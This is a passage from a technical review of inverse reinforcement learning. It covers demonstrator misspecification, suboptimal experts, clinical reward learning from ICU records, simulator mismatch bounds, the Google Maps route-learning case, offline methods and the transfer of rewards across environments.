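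If a driver is twice as sensitive to differences in reward as the learner assumes, she behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone whose costs are all doubled. The learner infers doubled costs but still ranks her options correctly. Alice's procrastination is different because, under every harmless change to her reward, the best plan is still to write the paper on the first day. A model without procrastination can therefore explain her delay only as noise or a lack of interest.

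Misjudging how careful someone is can therefore be harmless, but missing a systematic habit usually does harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) extends this analysis to how far the inferred reward is from the true one, and states that no model of human behaviour will ever be completely accurate.

### Limits on how bad the mistakes were

One response is to assume less about demonstrators' mistakes. IRLEED, which estimates how reliable each demonstrator is, still needs a formula for how people err. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) requires only an upper limit ε on how much reward each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy. The method keeps only the reward functions that satisfy every demonstrator's limit.

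Take two drivers who share the same values, and let a minute cost 1 and the ice cost c. The main road is two minutes longer than the short cut, so it is the better road if c is above 2. One driver picks a road at random, and the designer says that she loses at most 1.5 per trip on average. If c is above 2, she loses c − 2 on half of her trips, so

0.5 × (c − 2) ≤ 1.5, which means c ≤ 5

If c is below 2, the same reasoning gives a lower limit of −1. The other driver takes the main road nine times in ten, and the designer says that this driver loses at most 0.5, so c is between 1.4 and 7. Combining the limits from both drivers gives a range of 1.4 to 5, which includes the 4.2 from the earlier example.

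Adding a driver can only shrink the range. Kim and colleagues also prove that a group of mediocre demonstrators can be enough to identify rewards that favour the best policy, as long as their strengths together cover the task. In one test, 20 simulated demonstrators crossed a grid with 20 portals, and each knew how to use only one. The researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short under the learned reward. With their method, this gap shrank from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20. With maximum-entropy IRL it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method treats whatever people do most often as good.

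A test with a small language model gave a similar result. Five demonstrators each knew one of five arithmetic tools. The learned reward scored a correct answer higher than a nearly correct one 70% of the time, compared with 32% for maximum-entropy IRL.

Someone still has to supply the limits. If the designer had said that the random driver loses at most 1 per trip, the upper end of the range would have been 4, which excludes the true cost of 4.2. When nobody knows the limits, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking the results. The method also needs help choosing among the remaining rewards, since a reward that scores everything equally satisfies any limit. Kim and colleagues choose the reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy that someone knows or assumes is much worse.

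Another approach judges experts against their colleagues. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, applied it to 4,488 patients with hypotension and 6,224 with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They first used maximum-entropy IRL to learn a reward from all the records. They then scored each patient's treatment by how far the doctors' actions fell short of the best ones under that reward, removed the worst-scoring half, and learned a new reward from the rest.

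This method can treat decisions based on hidden knowledge as errors. In the hospital where 10% of patients are allergic to drug A, the first reward favours A, so the allergic patients' treatment looks like a departure from good practice and pruning removes it. The second reward then favours A even more strongly. Bovenzi and colleagues acknowledge that a bad first model could lead them to delete relevant data. They also found no link between pruned treatment and death in hospital for either condition. They note that death is a crude measure, but the result does not support the idea that the pruned treatments were worse for patients.

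A doctor would probably also question the sepsis rewards because, after pruning, patients in the 25 best-scoring states were breathing 100% oxygen on average. Ordinary air is 21% oxygen, and doctors generally reserve pure oxygen for people who are very ill.

### What clinicians made of the rewards

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez showed their learned reward to a practising intensivist. The reward gave significant scores to only about 73 of the 243 combinations, and it penalised low blood pressure, low urine output and a high heart rate. The intensivist agreed with these patterns and with the range for low urine output. But the reward treated blood pressure as low only below about 47, a lower threshold than he expected. He thought this could still make sense, because a doctor might act at 55 to keep a patient from reaching 47.

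He disagreed with some of the middle scores. The reward sometimes gave creatinine more weight than blood pressure, although fluids and vasopressors do little to change creatinine. The researchers also had reason to trust the middle scores less, because these varied between training runs while the extremes stayed much the same. They did not show him the neural network reward, which matched the doctors' actions more often, because they had no clear way to summarise it.

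This review caught a real fault, but it is weak evidence that the rest of the reward is right. It relied on one doctor, who knew he was looking at the algorithm's answer and could rationalize an unexpected number. In a stricter test, several doctors would try to pick out the learned reward from a set that included plausible false ones.

*Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Liu and Zhao, 2019) involved clinicians at an earlier stage. The paper covers when to take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative to give them. The data came from 707 admissions of patients who received the sedative propofol at the same hospital, leaving out those who spent less than 24 hours on the ventilator or were not successfully discharged. The state had 13 features, including age, heart rate and oxygen levels. Clinicians at a Pennsylvania hospital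 guided the design of a seven-part reward, and IRL estimated the weight of each part.

An IRL method that matches feature counts failed to converge. Yu and colleagues blame features that depended on how long patients stayed, which in turn depended on matters such as a shortage of beds. They switched to a Bayesian method, which scores possible rewards by how probable they make the doctors' actions. It gave these weights:

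| Part of the reward | Inferred weight |
|---|---|
| Vital signs within a safe range | 0.26 |
| Penalty for sharp changes in vital signs | 0.06 |
| Taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Each further step off the ventilator | 0.12 |
| Penalty for being off it with unsafe oxygen readings or settings | 0.08 |
| Each further step on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| Penalty for putting the patient back on it | 0.02 |

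Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors care most about keeping vital signs stable and avoiding extra time on the ventilator. The evidence for this is thin, because very different weights predicted the doctors' behaviour almost equally well. A policy trained on the inferred weights matched the doctors' combined decisions 53.9% of the time, and one trained on seven equal weights matched them 53.5% of the time. Both policies matched more than 99% of the ventilator decisions, but each step lasts ten minutes and a patient's ventilator status rarely changes in that time, so a rule that never changed it would probably do well too.

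The largest weight is also ambiguous. The text describes extra time on the ventilator as a cost, but the printed formula adds that term to the reward, and the weights cannot be negative. Taken literally, the formula means the doctors most wanted to keep patients on the ventilator. This may be a misprint. Yu and colleagues do not report that clinicians reviewed the inferred weights, though clinicians would have had good reason to ask about this one.

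### When the experts disagree

A reviewer's judgment is most useful when other experts would agree with it. Hypotension is a difficult case because doctors disagree about how to apply the existing guidelines. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding the situations in which clinicians choose very different treatments. In those situations, a single reward learned from all clinicians' records may describe a compromise that no doctor would endorse.

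*Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* describes clinical IRL as assuming that doctors' decisions are close to optimal and reflect one coherent reward. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that their records mix the decisions of many people. One remedy is to separate the demonstrators. Arora's thesis does this for two ways of sorting onions, picking up each onion to inspect it or rolling many at once to expose their hidden sides. A similar method might separate cautious doctors from aggressive ones, but someone would still have to choose which group's reward the machine should follow.

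Experts' descriptions of their own goals can also be wrong. *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (2019) presents IRL as a way to find out whether clinicians' true goals match their stated ones. If a doctor rejects part of a learned reward, the algorithm may have made an error or found a habit that she doesn't know she has. Clinicians can help tell which by looking at individual cases. In *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021), the researchers made their treatment recommendations short enough to discuss one by one, and clinicians could suggest whether each made medical sense or came from a hidden confounder.

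## The environment needed for training, and what an inexact copy costs

Besides good demonstrations and an expert to interpret them, most IRL algorithms need a way for the inner loop to find a new policy after every change to the reward. This takes one line of arithmetic for a driver choosing between two roads, but for a robot it takes an environment that the learner can run thousands of times, usually a simulator.

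### What the inner loop costs

*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports results on four simulated robot-control tasks for an IRL method that also reused the expert's recordings to train its policy. The method needed 140 to 299 rounds to reach 90% of the expert's performance. Each round took 5,000 simulator steps, for a total of 0.7 to 1.5 million. A physical robot that acts 20 times a second would need 10 to 21 hours of continuous movement to learn one task.

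Harder tasks can require far more interaction with the environment. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* that standard IRL can need on the order of |A|^T interactions, where |A| is the number of actions and T the number of decisions. Their proof uses a branching tree in which only one final branch earns any reward, so the learner may have to try them all. With two actions and 30 decisions, that is about a billion branches, and the learner has to search again whenever its guess at the reward changes. Imitating the expert directly would be easy in this tree, because she always turns left.

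Economists faced the same difficulty when they tried to infer people's preferences from sequences of choices. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that their models and maximum-entropy IRL are the same probabilistic model. John Rust's 1987 algorithm already had an inner loop.

### What a copy has to match

A simulator for IRL has to match the real environment in five respects:

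- States. The simulator has to represent whatever the expert reacted to. If it has no ice, it cannot show why she avoided a road.
- The transition law. This has to be right for bad actions as well as good ones, because the early policies in the inner loop will try them.
- Starting conditions. If the recorded trips all begin at 8 a.m. and the simulated ones begin at random hours, the feature counts will differ even when the policies are identical.
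- Other agents. Pedestrians and other drivers react to what the car does.
- The end of an episode. The simulator needs a rule for when a trip is over and what happens to the score after that.

The starting conditions are usually the easiest to match, since the designer can copy them from the recordings. The rule for ending an episode is easy to write but easy to get wrong. Suppose each minute of driving has a reward of −1 and the simulator stops at a crash with no further penalty. Crashing after one minute then scores −1, while arriving after ten minutes scores −10. The expert never crashes, so a learner with a feature for crashes will give them a large penalty. A learner without that feature may instead assign a positive reward to time spent driving.

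Other agents and the physics of slipping and contact are probably the hardest parts of an environment to copy. Recordings of an expert driver show how other drivers responded to competent driving, but contain little about how they would respond to a car that brakes for no reason. A skid depends on the tyres, the road surface and the temperature, and good drivers rarely skid, so their recordings contain few examples.

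Errors in the copy can end up in the reward. Take the driver whose main road takes 10 minutes and whose icy short cut takes 8. She chooses the main road on nine winter mornings out of ten, which puts the cost of ice at 4.2 minutes. Suppose the simulator ignores the effect of ice on speed and has cars cross the short cut in 6 minutes. The equation becomes

exp(−10 + 6 + c) = 9, so c = 4 + ln 9, or about 6.2

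The two-minute error in the transition law has produced an equal error in the reward. In the simulator, the learned policy still takes the main road nine times in ten, so comparing its choices with hers would not reveal the error. On real roads, a planner with this reward would accept a five-minute detour to avoid the ice, but she would not. Comparing simulated travel times with recorded ones would catch this particular error. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) makes the general point that what a learner infers about someone's preferences depends on what it assumes about how the world works.

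### A bound on the loss from a wrong transition law

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, worked out how much an inexact transition law can cost. They compare two learners that both train in the copy. One learns from an expert who also acted in the copy, and the other from an expert who acted in the real environment. Everything except the transition law is the same. The difference between their policies' total rewards, measured in the copy by the expert's true standard, is at most

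2γ · Rmax / (1 − γ)² × D

Rmax is the largest size of the reward in any state. D is the largest total-variation distance between the two transition laws, which is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one law's prediction into the other's. If a left turn always works in the copy but fails 1% of the time on the real road, the distance for that action is 0.01. D is the largest such distance over all states and actions. (Viano and colleagues use a measure of distance twice as large, so their formula has no 2.)

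A learner with discount factor γ effectively looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. The square arises because the learner can make a mistake at each of those steps, and each mistake can affect the reward for about 1/(1 − γ) more steps.

If D = 0.01 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the bound at γ = 0.9 is 1.8 out of a largest possible total reward of 10, so the learner is sure to get most of the reward it could have earned. At γ = 0.99, the bound rises to 198, but the largest possible total is only 100, so the bound guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 out of 100 would require the copy's probabilities to be right to within about 1 part in 2,000 for every action in every state.

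The bound is an upper limit. Actual losses can be far below it, so a 1% error would not necessarily ruin a real system. Viano and colleagues give a three-state example that is easy to restate in terms of driving. At a junction, the correct turn leads to a good road, worth 1 per step forever, and the wrong turn leads to a ditch, worth −1 per step forever. On the real road, the expert always turns correctly but slides on ice into the ditch 1% of the time. The copy has no ice, so a learner can reach the ditch there only by taking the wrong turn. To match how often the expert visits each state, it takes the wrong turn 1% of the time.

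The loss in this example is γ/(1 − γ) × 2D, which is 1.98 at γ = 0.99, a hundredth of the bound. Viano and colleagues describe their bound as tight and cite this example as support. The example shows that the loss can grow in proportion to the mismatch, but its loss lacks the second factor of 1/(1 − γ), which makes the bound so large for tasks with long horizons.

D is also a crude measure of a simulator's quality. One badly modelled state determines its value, even if the car almost never goes there. If the simulator and the real car are both fully predictable, and the simulator puts the car one millimetre from where it really ends up, the two predictions do not overlap and D is 1, its maximum. Such a simulator could still be excellent for training. The bound also covers only performance in the simulator, and a policy that works there may lose more in the real environment.

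### Google Maps, where the copy is nearly exact

Route planning avoids most of these problems. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), a team at Google used IRL to infer what travellers want from a route. The team describes the work as the largest published application of IRL to a real-world setting. The states were 200 million road segments covering the world, and the actions were turns from one segment to the next. A turn always leads to the same road, so the map supplies the transition law. Other drivers affect the model only through the predicted travel time for each segment.

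Ordinary users provided the demonstrations for free by driving with navigation switched on. The team used 110 million trips for training and 10 million for testing, all from a two-week period. The average car trip was 9.7 km long and crossed about 100 road segments. The project still needed expert knowledge to clean the data. People with at least five years' experience of curating routing data helped remove trips with loops, poor GPS signals or unusual lengths.

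The inner loop was the main obstacle. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, explains that the learner has to consider every reasonable route between a trip's start and its destination, so the team could not cut the map into pieces smaller than a metropolitan area. They divided the world into regions, trained a separate reward for each, and made three changes to speed up the calculation:

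1. They merged road segments that offer no choice of turn. Together with a more compact way of storing large junctions, this made training 2.7 times as fast.
2. They started each backward calculation from the best route to the destination instead of from nothing, which saved another 16%.
3. They limited the full maximum-entropy calculation to a fixed number of segments from the recorded route. Beyond that, the model assumes that the driver simply follows the best route. With a limit of ten segments, training was 70% faster than with ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, and the routes were slightly more accurate.

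The team suggests that the limit improved accuracy because people plan the next few turns carefully and the rest of a trip only roughly.

Maximum-entropy IRL adds up the weights of all possible routes, including ones that wander for ever, so the researchers also had to keep this sum finite. If every junction has three onward roads and each segment carries a penalty of r, there are 3ⁿ routes of n segments, each with a weight of exp(−rn). The sum is finite only if r is above ln 3, or about 1.1. Below that, the endless routes outweigh the sensible ones and the model's drivers never arrive. The researchers avoided this by carefully choosing starting values, step sizes and stopping rules.

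Training the final model required no driving, but it took 1.4 GPU-years on a large cluster, equivalent to about 12,000 hours on a single graphics processor. The existing Google Maps method, which combined travel time with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads, exactly matched 42.8% of the recorded car routes worldwide. The learned reward matched 49.6%, a relative improvement of 15.9%. For two-wheelers such as mopeds and scooters, the match rate rose from about 45% to 56%, which the team reports as a 24.1% improvement. The two-wheeler result covers only nine test cities because the data did not cover the whole world.

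Most of the improvement came from using a larger reward model. In the same nine cities, the existing method matched 42.7% of car routes. Ordinary maximum-entropy IRL matched 45.2% with a simple reward and 50.1% with a much larger one that combined a neural network with a separate adjustment for every road segment. The new algorithm reached 50.3% with the same large reward, so its main contribution was to make training computationally practical.

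An exact match with a user's route is also an imperfect measure of what people want. Some drivers probably followed the route Google Maps suggested, which would favour the existing method in the comparison. The researchers acknowledge that some of the learned rewards will not reflect users' true preferences. Barnes mentions improvements in live tests with users but gives no figures.

The reward learned by IRL can compensate for errors in the environment. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private property because it had a large gate across it, so Google Maps sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The gate is almost never closed, and users regularly drove through it. IRL learned a large positive reward for the gated segment, which offset the penalty. Interpreting this reward as a preference would wrongly suggest that drivers especially like that segment. In Spokane, the map showed a road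 as open although flexible posts blocked it, and the model learned a large negative reward for that segment.

These corrections are useful as long as the map stays wrong. If someone later removes the private-property mark but keeps the learned reward, the reward will overvalue the road, and the planner may send drivers out of their way to use it. The team found these cases by looking at the segments with the largest adjustments. This is a good way to check a map, but a person has to work out what each adjustment means.

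The rewards also worked less well outside the regions where the team had trained them. The researchers attribute the drop to local preferences, but local differences in road data could produce a similar drop, and their test does not distinguish between the two. The adjustments for individual road segments cannot be used in another region, because each applies only to its own segment.

Google Maps is strong evidence that IRL can handle an enormous environment when the transition law is known and easy to compute. It provides little evidence about tasks where the designer has to model friction or other people's reactions. Those tasks need a method that either requires fewer simulator runs or works with an inaccurate simulator.

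### Fewer runs in the simulator

The simplest way to reduce computation is to stop the inner loop early. *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) introduces ML-IRL, which alternates between improving the policy by one step and adjusting the reward by one step. The policy is always slightly out of date, but the paper proves that the procedure still converges if the policy learns faster than the reward changes. Another shortcut, IQ-Learn, learns the long-term values of actions directly and derives the reward from them. It copies experts well in the original environment, but its rewards tend to be less accurate because the learned values already depend on that environment's transition law.

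Swamy and colleagues instead reduce the search by starting many of the learner's practice runs from states in the expert's recordings. For example, a learner looking for the exit of a maze can start one step from the exit, then two steps away, and so on. The number of interactions per round then grows with T³|A|² instead of the old worst case of |A|^T. For a fixed set of candidate policies and rewards, doubling the task length T multiplies that number by eight instead of squaring it.

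However, a learner that always starts from the expert's states gets too little practice at reaching them on its own. In the worst case, its loss grows with T², as in behavioural cloning. FILTER, the practical version of the method, mixes starts from expert states with ordinary starts. An even mix worked best on simulated walking tasks, while starting every run from an expert state worked better in mazes. FILTER found good policies faster than a strong standard IRL method on four of five tasks.

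This method needs less simulator time, but the simulator must be able to place the learner in any recorded state. Most simulators can do this easily. With a real robot, it could mean setting up the machine in mid-stride at the right speed, and Swamy and colleagues say it is not clear how to do this in the real world.

### Environments learned from recordings

If no simulator is available, the learner can try to build one from data. *Offline* IRL uses only existing recordings, with no further trial and error. This suits hospitals, where testing an unfinished policy on patients would be unacceptable.

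A model learned from recordings is least reliable in situations that the recordings rarely cover, and a policy trained in the model is likely to end up in those situations. *RENEW* (2026) describes how a policy that plans in such a model finds and exploits the transitions that the model gets wrong. If the model predicts that cars pass through a certain wall, the policy will learn to drive through it. *World Models* (2026), a survey, adds that small prediction errors can build up quickly over a long simulated run, and that the most accurate model is not always the most useful for choosing actions.

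The usual remedy is to make the policy avoid unfamiliar places. Zeng, Li and colleagues apply it to IRL in a method called Offline ML-IRL:

1. Train several models of the transition law on the recordings.
2. Give each state and action a penalty U that grows with the uncertainty of the models' predictions, for instance with how much they disagree.
3. Improve the policy by one step inside the learned environment, using the current reward plus the penalty.
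4. Adjust the reward to make the expert's recorded actions more likely, and return to step 3.

They prove that the recordings only have to cover the states the expert visits and the actions she takes there, not the whole environment. With that coverage, the method's objective is close to the true likelihood of her actions. Halving the remaining error takes about four times as many recorded transitions.

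This guarantee covers only how well a reward explains the expert's actions inside the learned environment. If a driver never takes the short cut, the model's travel time for it is a guess. The inferred penalty for ice depends on that guess, so it can be badly wrong even when the guarantee holds.

The penalty that protects the policy during training can also distort the learned reward. Suppose the driver takes the short cut so rarely that the models disagree about it, and the resulting penalty is equivalent to 3 minutes. That penalty explains part of her avoidance. The learner can explain the rest by setting her dislike of ice at 1.2, which underestimates it by 3 minutes.

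A recent comparison suggests that learned environments are a poor substitute for real ones. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, tested nine methods on six simulated tasks, including mazes, a kitchen and a robot hand that turns a pen. They measured how closely each learned reward followed the true one, on a scale where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 is no linear relationship. These are six of the methods:

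| Method | What it uses during training | Average correlation with the true reward | Hours of training, kitchen task |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML-IRL | Simulator | 0.69 | 18.4 |
| AIRL | Simulator | 0.66 | 9.6 |
| IQ-Learn | Simulator | 0.53 | 13.7 |
| CLARE | Recordings and a learned model | 0.54 | 7.8 |
| Offline ML-IRL | Recordings and a learned model | 0.47 | 6.8 |
| LFIRL (the new method) | Recordings | 0.77 | 1.9 |

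The offline version of ML-IRL replaces the simulator with a learned model, which cut the correlation from 0.69 to 0.47. When the task was to push a T-shaped block into place, this version's reward correctly distinguished good runs from bad ones only 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Zeng, Li and colleagues had found that their method performed much better than earlier offline methods, but they tested it on different tasks and data.

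LFIRL removes the inner loop altogether. It starts with a diffusion policy, a neural network that turns random noise into expert-like actions in small steps. To do this, the network has to learn in which direction to change an action to make it more like the expert's. In the maximum-entropy model, the logarithm of an action's probability is Q(s,a) − V(s), and V does not depend on the action. The direction that makes an action more probable is therefore also the direction in which its long-term value Q rises:

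∇ₐ log π(a|s) = ∇ₐ Q(s,a)

The method fits Q to these directions, computes V from Q, and gets the reward by subtraction, r = Q(s,a) − γV(s′). Adding any function of the state to Q does not change the directions, so they cannot determine that function. This is the same freedom as in potential shaping, so in theory the choice of function does not affect the best policy. But the rewards were consistently worse when Chen and colleagues left out the step that estimates it.

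LFIRL averaged 0.77 without running the simulator during training, which is impressive, and it was two to three times as fast as the quickest competitor on most tasks. But it still depends on an environment in two ways. First, it needs recordings of a reference policy as well as the expert's demonstrations. That policy can be as simple as choosing actions at random, but someone has to collect the recordings, and driving randomly on a public road would be dangerous. Second, anyone who wants a policy has to train it on the learned reward afterwards, which Chen and colleagues did in the original simulator for the mazes and the kitchen. LFIRL also did worse when they cut the number of demonstrations to a half or a quarter.

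### Training against an opponent

A designer who knows that a simulator is inexact can also train the policy to handle a range of possible errors. Viano and colleagues train against the worst transition law within a certain distance of the simulator's. They do this by adding an opponent that takes control with a small probability, 1 − α, and makes the most harmful move available. Zhou and Li handle uncertainty about the reward in a similar way, by training against the worst reward that fits the demonstrations.

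In the ditch example, the expert slides off the road 1% of the time, so the designer lets the opponent steer 1% of the time. The opponent always chooses the ditch, which accounts for all of the expert's visits to it. The learner can then match the expert's record while always turning correctly, and its loss falls from 1.98 to zero.

The general guarantee is less encouraging. The robust method's bound is 398, twice that of ordinary IRL, for a mismatch of 0.01, an opponent that steers 1% of the time and γ = 0.99. The evidence for the method is therefore mainly experimental. Viano and colleagues tested it on five kinds of grid, where up to 20% of the expert's moves and up to 10% of the learner's ended in a random cell. Ordinary IRL got worse as the difference between the two environments grew, while the robust version stayed closer to a policy trained on the true reward. When the expert's environment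 had little noise, the robust version sometimes did slightly worse than ordinary IRL because it was trained to handle errors that were not there.

The main results also use the best of four settings for the opponent's strength, but a designer without the true reward could not tell which setting was best. Viano and colleagues suggest setting the opponent's share of control to an estimate of D. If the estimate is too low, the loss again grows in proportion to the mismatch, and if it is too high, the policy becomes needlessly cautious. Estimating D reasonably well requires some recordings from the real environment, including from the places where the simulator is most likely to be wrong.

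## Using a learned reward in a different environment

An exact copy of the real environment would matter less if the learned reward carried over to other environments. A company could record drivers on a closed test track, where it knows the transition law well, infer their reward there, and train a policy for city streets. Training would still require the streets or a simulator of them, but the track would not have to resemble them closely. However, a reward that perfectly explains the drivers' behaviour on the track can still produce bad driving in the city.

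### What one environment reveals

Even unlimited demonstrations from one environment leave a lot open. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that the learner knows the transition law, the discount factor and the exact policy π of a maximum-entropy expert. They prove that the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

r(s,a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ·E[v(s′)]

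where v can be any function of the state, and the average is over the next state s′. The policy shows which actions the expert prefers in each state, but not how good the states themselves are. A grid with 100 states and four actions has 400 unknown reward values. The policy supplies 300 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to one. That leaves 100 values free, one for each state.

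The free part is potential shaping (with Φ = −v), which is harmless in a new environment only if the shaping term is computed from the state the agent actually reaches. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out that a reward defined only on states and actions has the old environment's next state built into it.

For example, a left turn at the church might take a commuter 1 km closer to home. The learned reward might include a shaping bonus of +1 for this progress, but the learner stores it as a bonus for the turn itself. If the council then changes the one-way system so that the same turn leads 1 km farther from home, the shaping term should become −1. The stored bonus is still +1, so a planner may send the car the wrong way.

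### Rewards that depend only on the state

One remedy is to stop the reward from depending on the action, so that it cannot contain a bonus for turning left. Fu and colleagues built this into AIRL by giving its classifier a score with two parts:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

During training, h can absorb the shaping. The learner then discards h and uses only g in the new environment. Fu and colleagues prove that g matches the true reward up to a constant if the true reward depends only on the state and the environment is deterministic. The transition law must also meet a condition that lets the learner separate the effect of the current state from that of the next one.

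The AIRL experiments tested transfer by training simulated experts on a known reward, hiding that reward from the learner, and substantially changing the transition law after the learner had inferred its own reward. New policies trained on the state-only reward were optimal or nearly optimal. Rewards that could depend on the action did badly, and in several cases they rewarded the learner for repeating the expert's old actions. GAIL, an imitation method that also uses a classifier but does not produce a reusable reward, matched AIRL in the original environments but did far worse in the changed ones.

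*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reused these environments, which change either the agent's mechanics or its surroundings. Its authors knew of no IRL method other than AIRL that had shown this kind of transfer in tasks with continuous movement. The early evidence therefore came from a few simulated tasks.

Restricting the reward to states also rules out many ordinary preferences. For example, the existing Google Maps method penalized U-turns, which are actions. A state-only reward cannot express a dislike of U-turns unless the state records how the car got there. Without that record, the learner may attribute the dislike to the places where a U-turn would have been useful, and needlessly avoid those places when the roads change.

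### What a second environment adds

The driver with the icy short cut shows how a second environment can reveal parts of a reward that the first cannot. Let m be her penalty for each minute of driving and c her penalty for ice. In July she takes the short cut, which saves two minutes, on 88% of mornings. In the maximum-entropy model, that means exp(2m) = 0.88/0.12, so m is about 1, but c could have any value because there is no ice. In January she takes the main road nine times in ten, so exp(c − 2m) = 9, or c = 2m + 2.2. The January drives alone would fit a driver who hardly cares about time and mildly dislikes ice, or one who cares a lot about both. Together, the two months give m of about 1 and c of about 4.2.

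The general argument has the same structure. If an expert has the same reward in two environments, the formula from Cao and colleagues must give the same answer in both, for every state and action:

log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁·E₁[v₁(s′)] = log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂·E₂[v₂(s′)]

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that behaviour in two environments fails to determine the reward if shaping the reward one way in the first environment and another way in the second can produce the same result. Cao and colleagues prove that if this is impossible, apart from trivial cases, the reward is determined up to a constant. In a task without an end, adding a constant never changes behaviour, so behaviour cannot be used to determine the constant.

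Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this condition into one that a computer can check easily. Write Tₐ for the table of transition probabilities under action a, and I for the identity matrix. The reward is fixed up to a constant if and only if

rank [ I − γ₁Tₐ¹ , I − γ₂Tₐ² ] = 2|S| − 1

where the matrix has one such block of rows for every action, and |S| is the number of states. The rank is the number of independent equations. There are 2|S| unknowns, one value per state in each environment, and the constant accounts for the missing one. A grid with 100 states and four actions gives 400 equations, of which 199 must be independent.

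In theory, this condition is often easy to satisfy. Rolland and colleagues found that two versions of such a grid were enough, one with 20% random noise in the moves and one with 40%. The condition also held for all 100 of the random 18-state examples they generated. Two experts in the same environment can be enough if they have different discount factors, meaning that one is more patient than the other, and the available actions lead to sufficiently different outcomes.

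But no number of experts is enough to fully determine the reward if the state includes something that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather or the stock market. A driver may love sunshine, but her choice of road cannot reveal this because it doesn't affect the weather. This often does no harm, because a planner using the learned reward cannot change the weather either. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition, under which the reward is good enough for a particular new environment if demonstrations there would not narrow it down any further. In a 400-state grid with wind, four experts who faced different wind patterns provided enough information for any other wind pattern, although their demonstrations did not fully determine the reward.

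Prior knowledge of the features can also remove the ambiguity. In a model of a company's investment decisions, the rank was 552 when it needed to be 799. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and new investment made it fully identifiable.

### A reversed reward that nearly fits

The rank condition gives a yes-or-no answer and assumes that the learner knows each expert's policy exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show how badly this can mislead a learner that has only a finite set of demonstrations. Their example has two states, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, and it is easy to restate in terms of the weather. A woman values each sunny day at 1 and each rainy day at 0. She lives in two towns in turn:

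- In Rainford, 75% of days are rainy whatever she does.
- In Sunbury, 25% of days are rainy, but one of her two actions on a rainy day raises the chance of rain the next day by a small amount β.

In Rainford her actions make no difference, so the maximum-entropy model predicts that she chooses at random. It predicts the same for someone who hates sunshine. The reversed reward, −1 for a sunny day, therefore fits her behaviour there perfectly.

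In Sunbury, if β is 0.01, she chooses the action that prolongs the rain on 49.8% of rainy days, and someone with the opposite taste would choose it on 50.2%. Telling the two apart with 95% confidence would take records of roughly 130,000 rainy days, even though the rank condition holds for any β above zero.

The reversed reward does its damage in a third place, where one action on a rainy day leads to permanent sunshine and the other keeps her in the rain. A policy trained on the reversed reward stays in the rain about 96% of the time. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report a loss of about 4.81, out of a best possible total of about 16.2. These figures are averages over starting in rain and starting in sunshine, and they include the maximum-entropy model's bonus for varied behaviour. The whole loss comes from rainy starts, where the policy loses about 9.6 out of 15.5. (The transition formula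 printed in the paper would give a loss of only about 1.1. It is probably a misprint, since the reported loss matches the version described here.)

AIRL's restriction would not rule out this error, because both the true reward and the reversed one depend only on the state. The error arises because the woman's choices had almost no consequences in either town and so revealed almost nothing about her taste in weather.

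### How different two environments are

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with *principal angles*. Under a given transition law, the possible shaping terms form a subspace of the space of all rewards. The subspaces for two transition laws both contain the constant rewards, much as two crossing planes share a line, so the first principal angle between them is zero. The second, θ₂, measures how far they tilt away from each other. It is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds, and a larger θ₂ makes it easier to tell the true reward from the false ones.

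This measure can give a very different result from a comparison of the transition probabilities. Rainford and Sunbury have very different weather, with a total-variation distance of at least 0.5. But if β were zero, the angle between them would be zero, because her actions would be equally useless in both towns. For small β, the angle grows in proportion to β. A second environment can therefore have very different transition probabilities from the first and still add almost nothing.

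For two experts in different environments, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the loss in any new environment is at most

ε / (η · σ · sin²(θ₂/2))

Here ε is a limit on how far each expert's behaviour falls short of the best possible under the learned reward, and η and σ are constants that depend on the task. When the angle is small, halving it makes the bound about four times as large.

The constants make the bound too loose to predict actual losses. With γ = 0.9, rewards of up to 1 and a standard maximum-entropy expert, the bound includes a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. It is more useful for choosing which pairs of environments to record.

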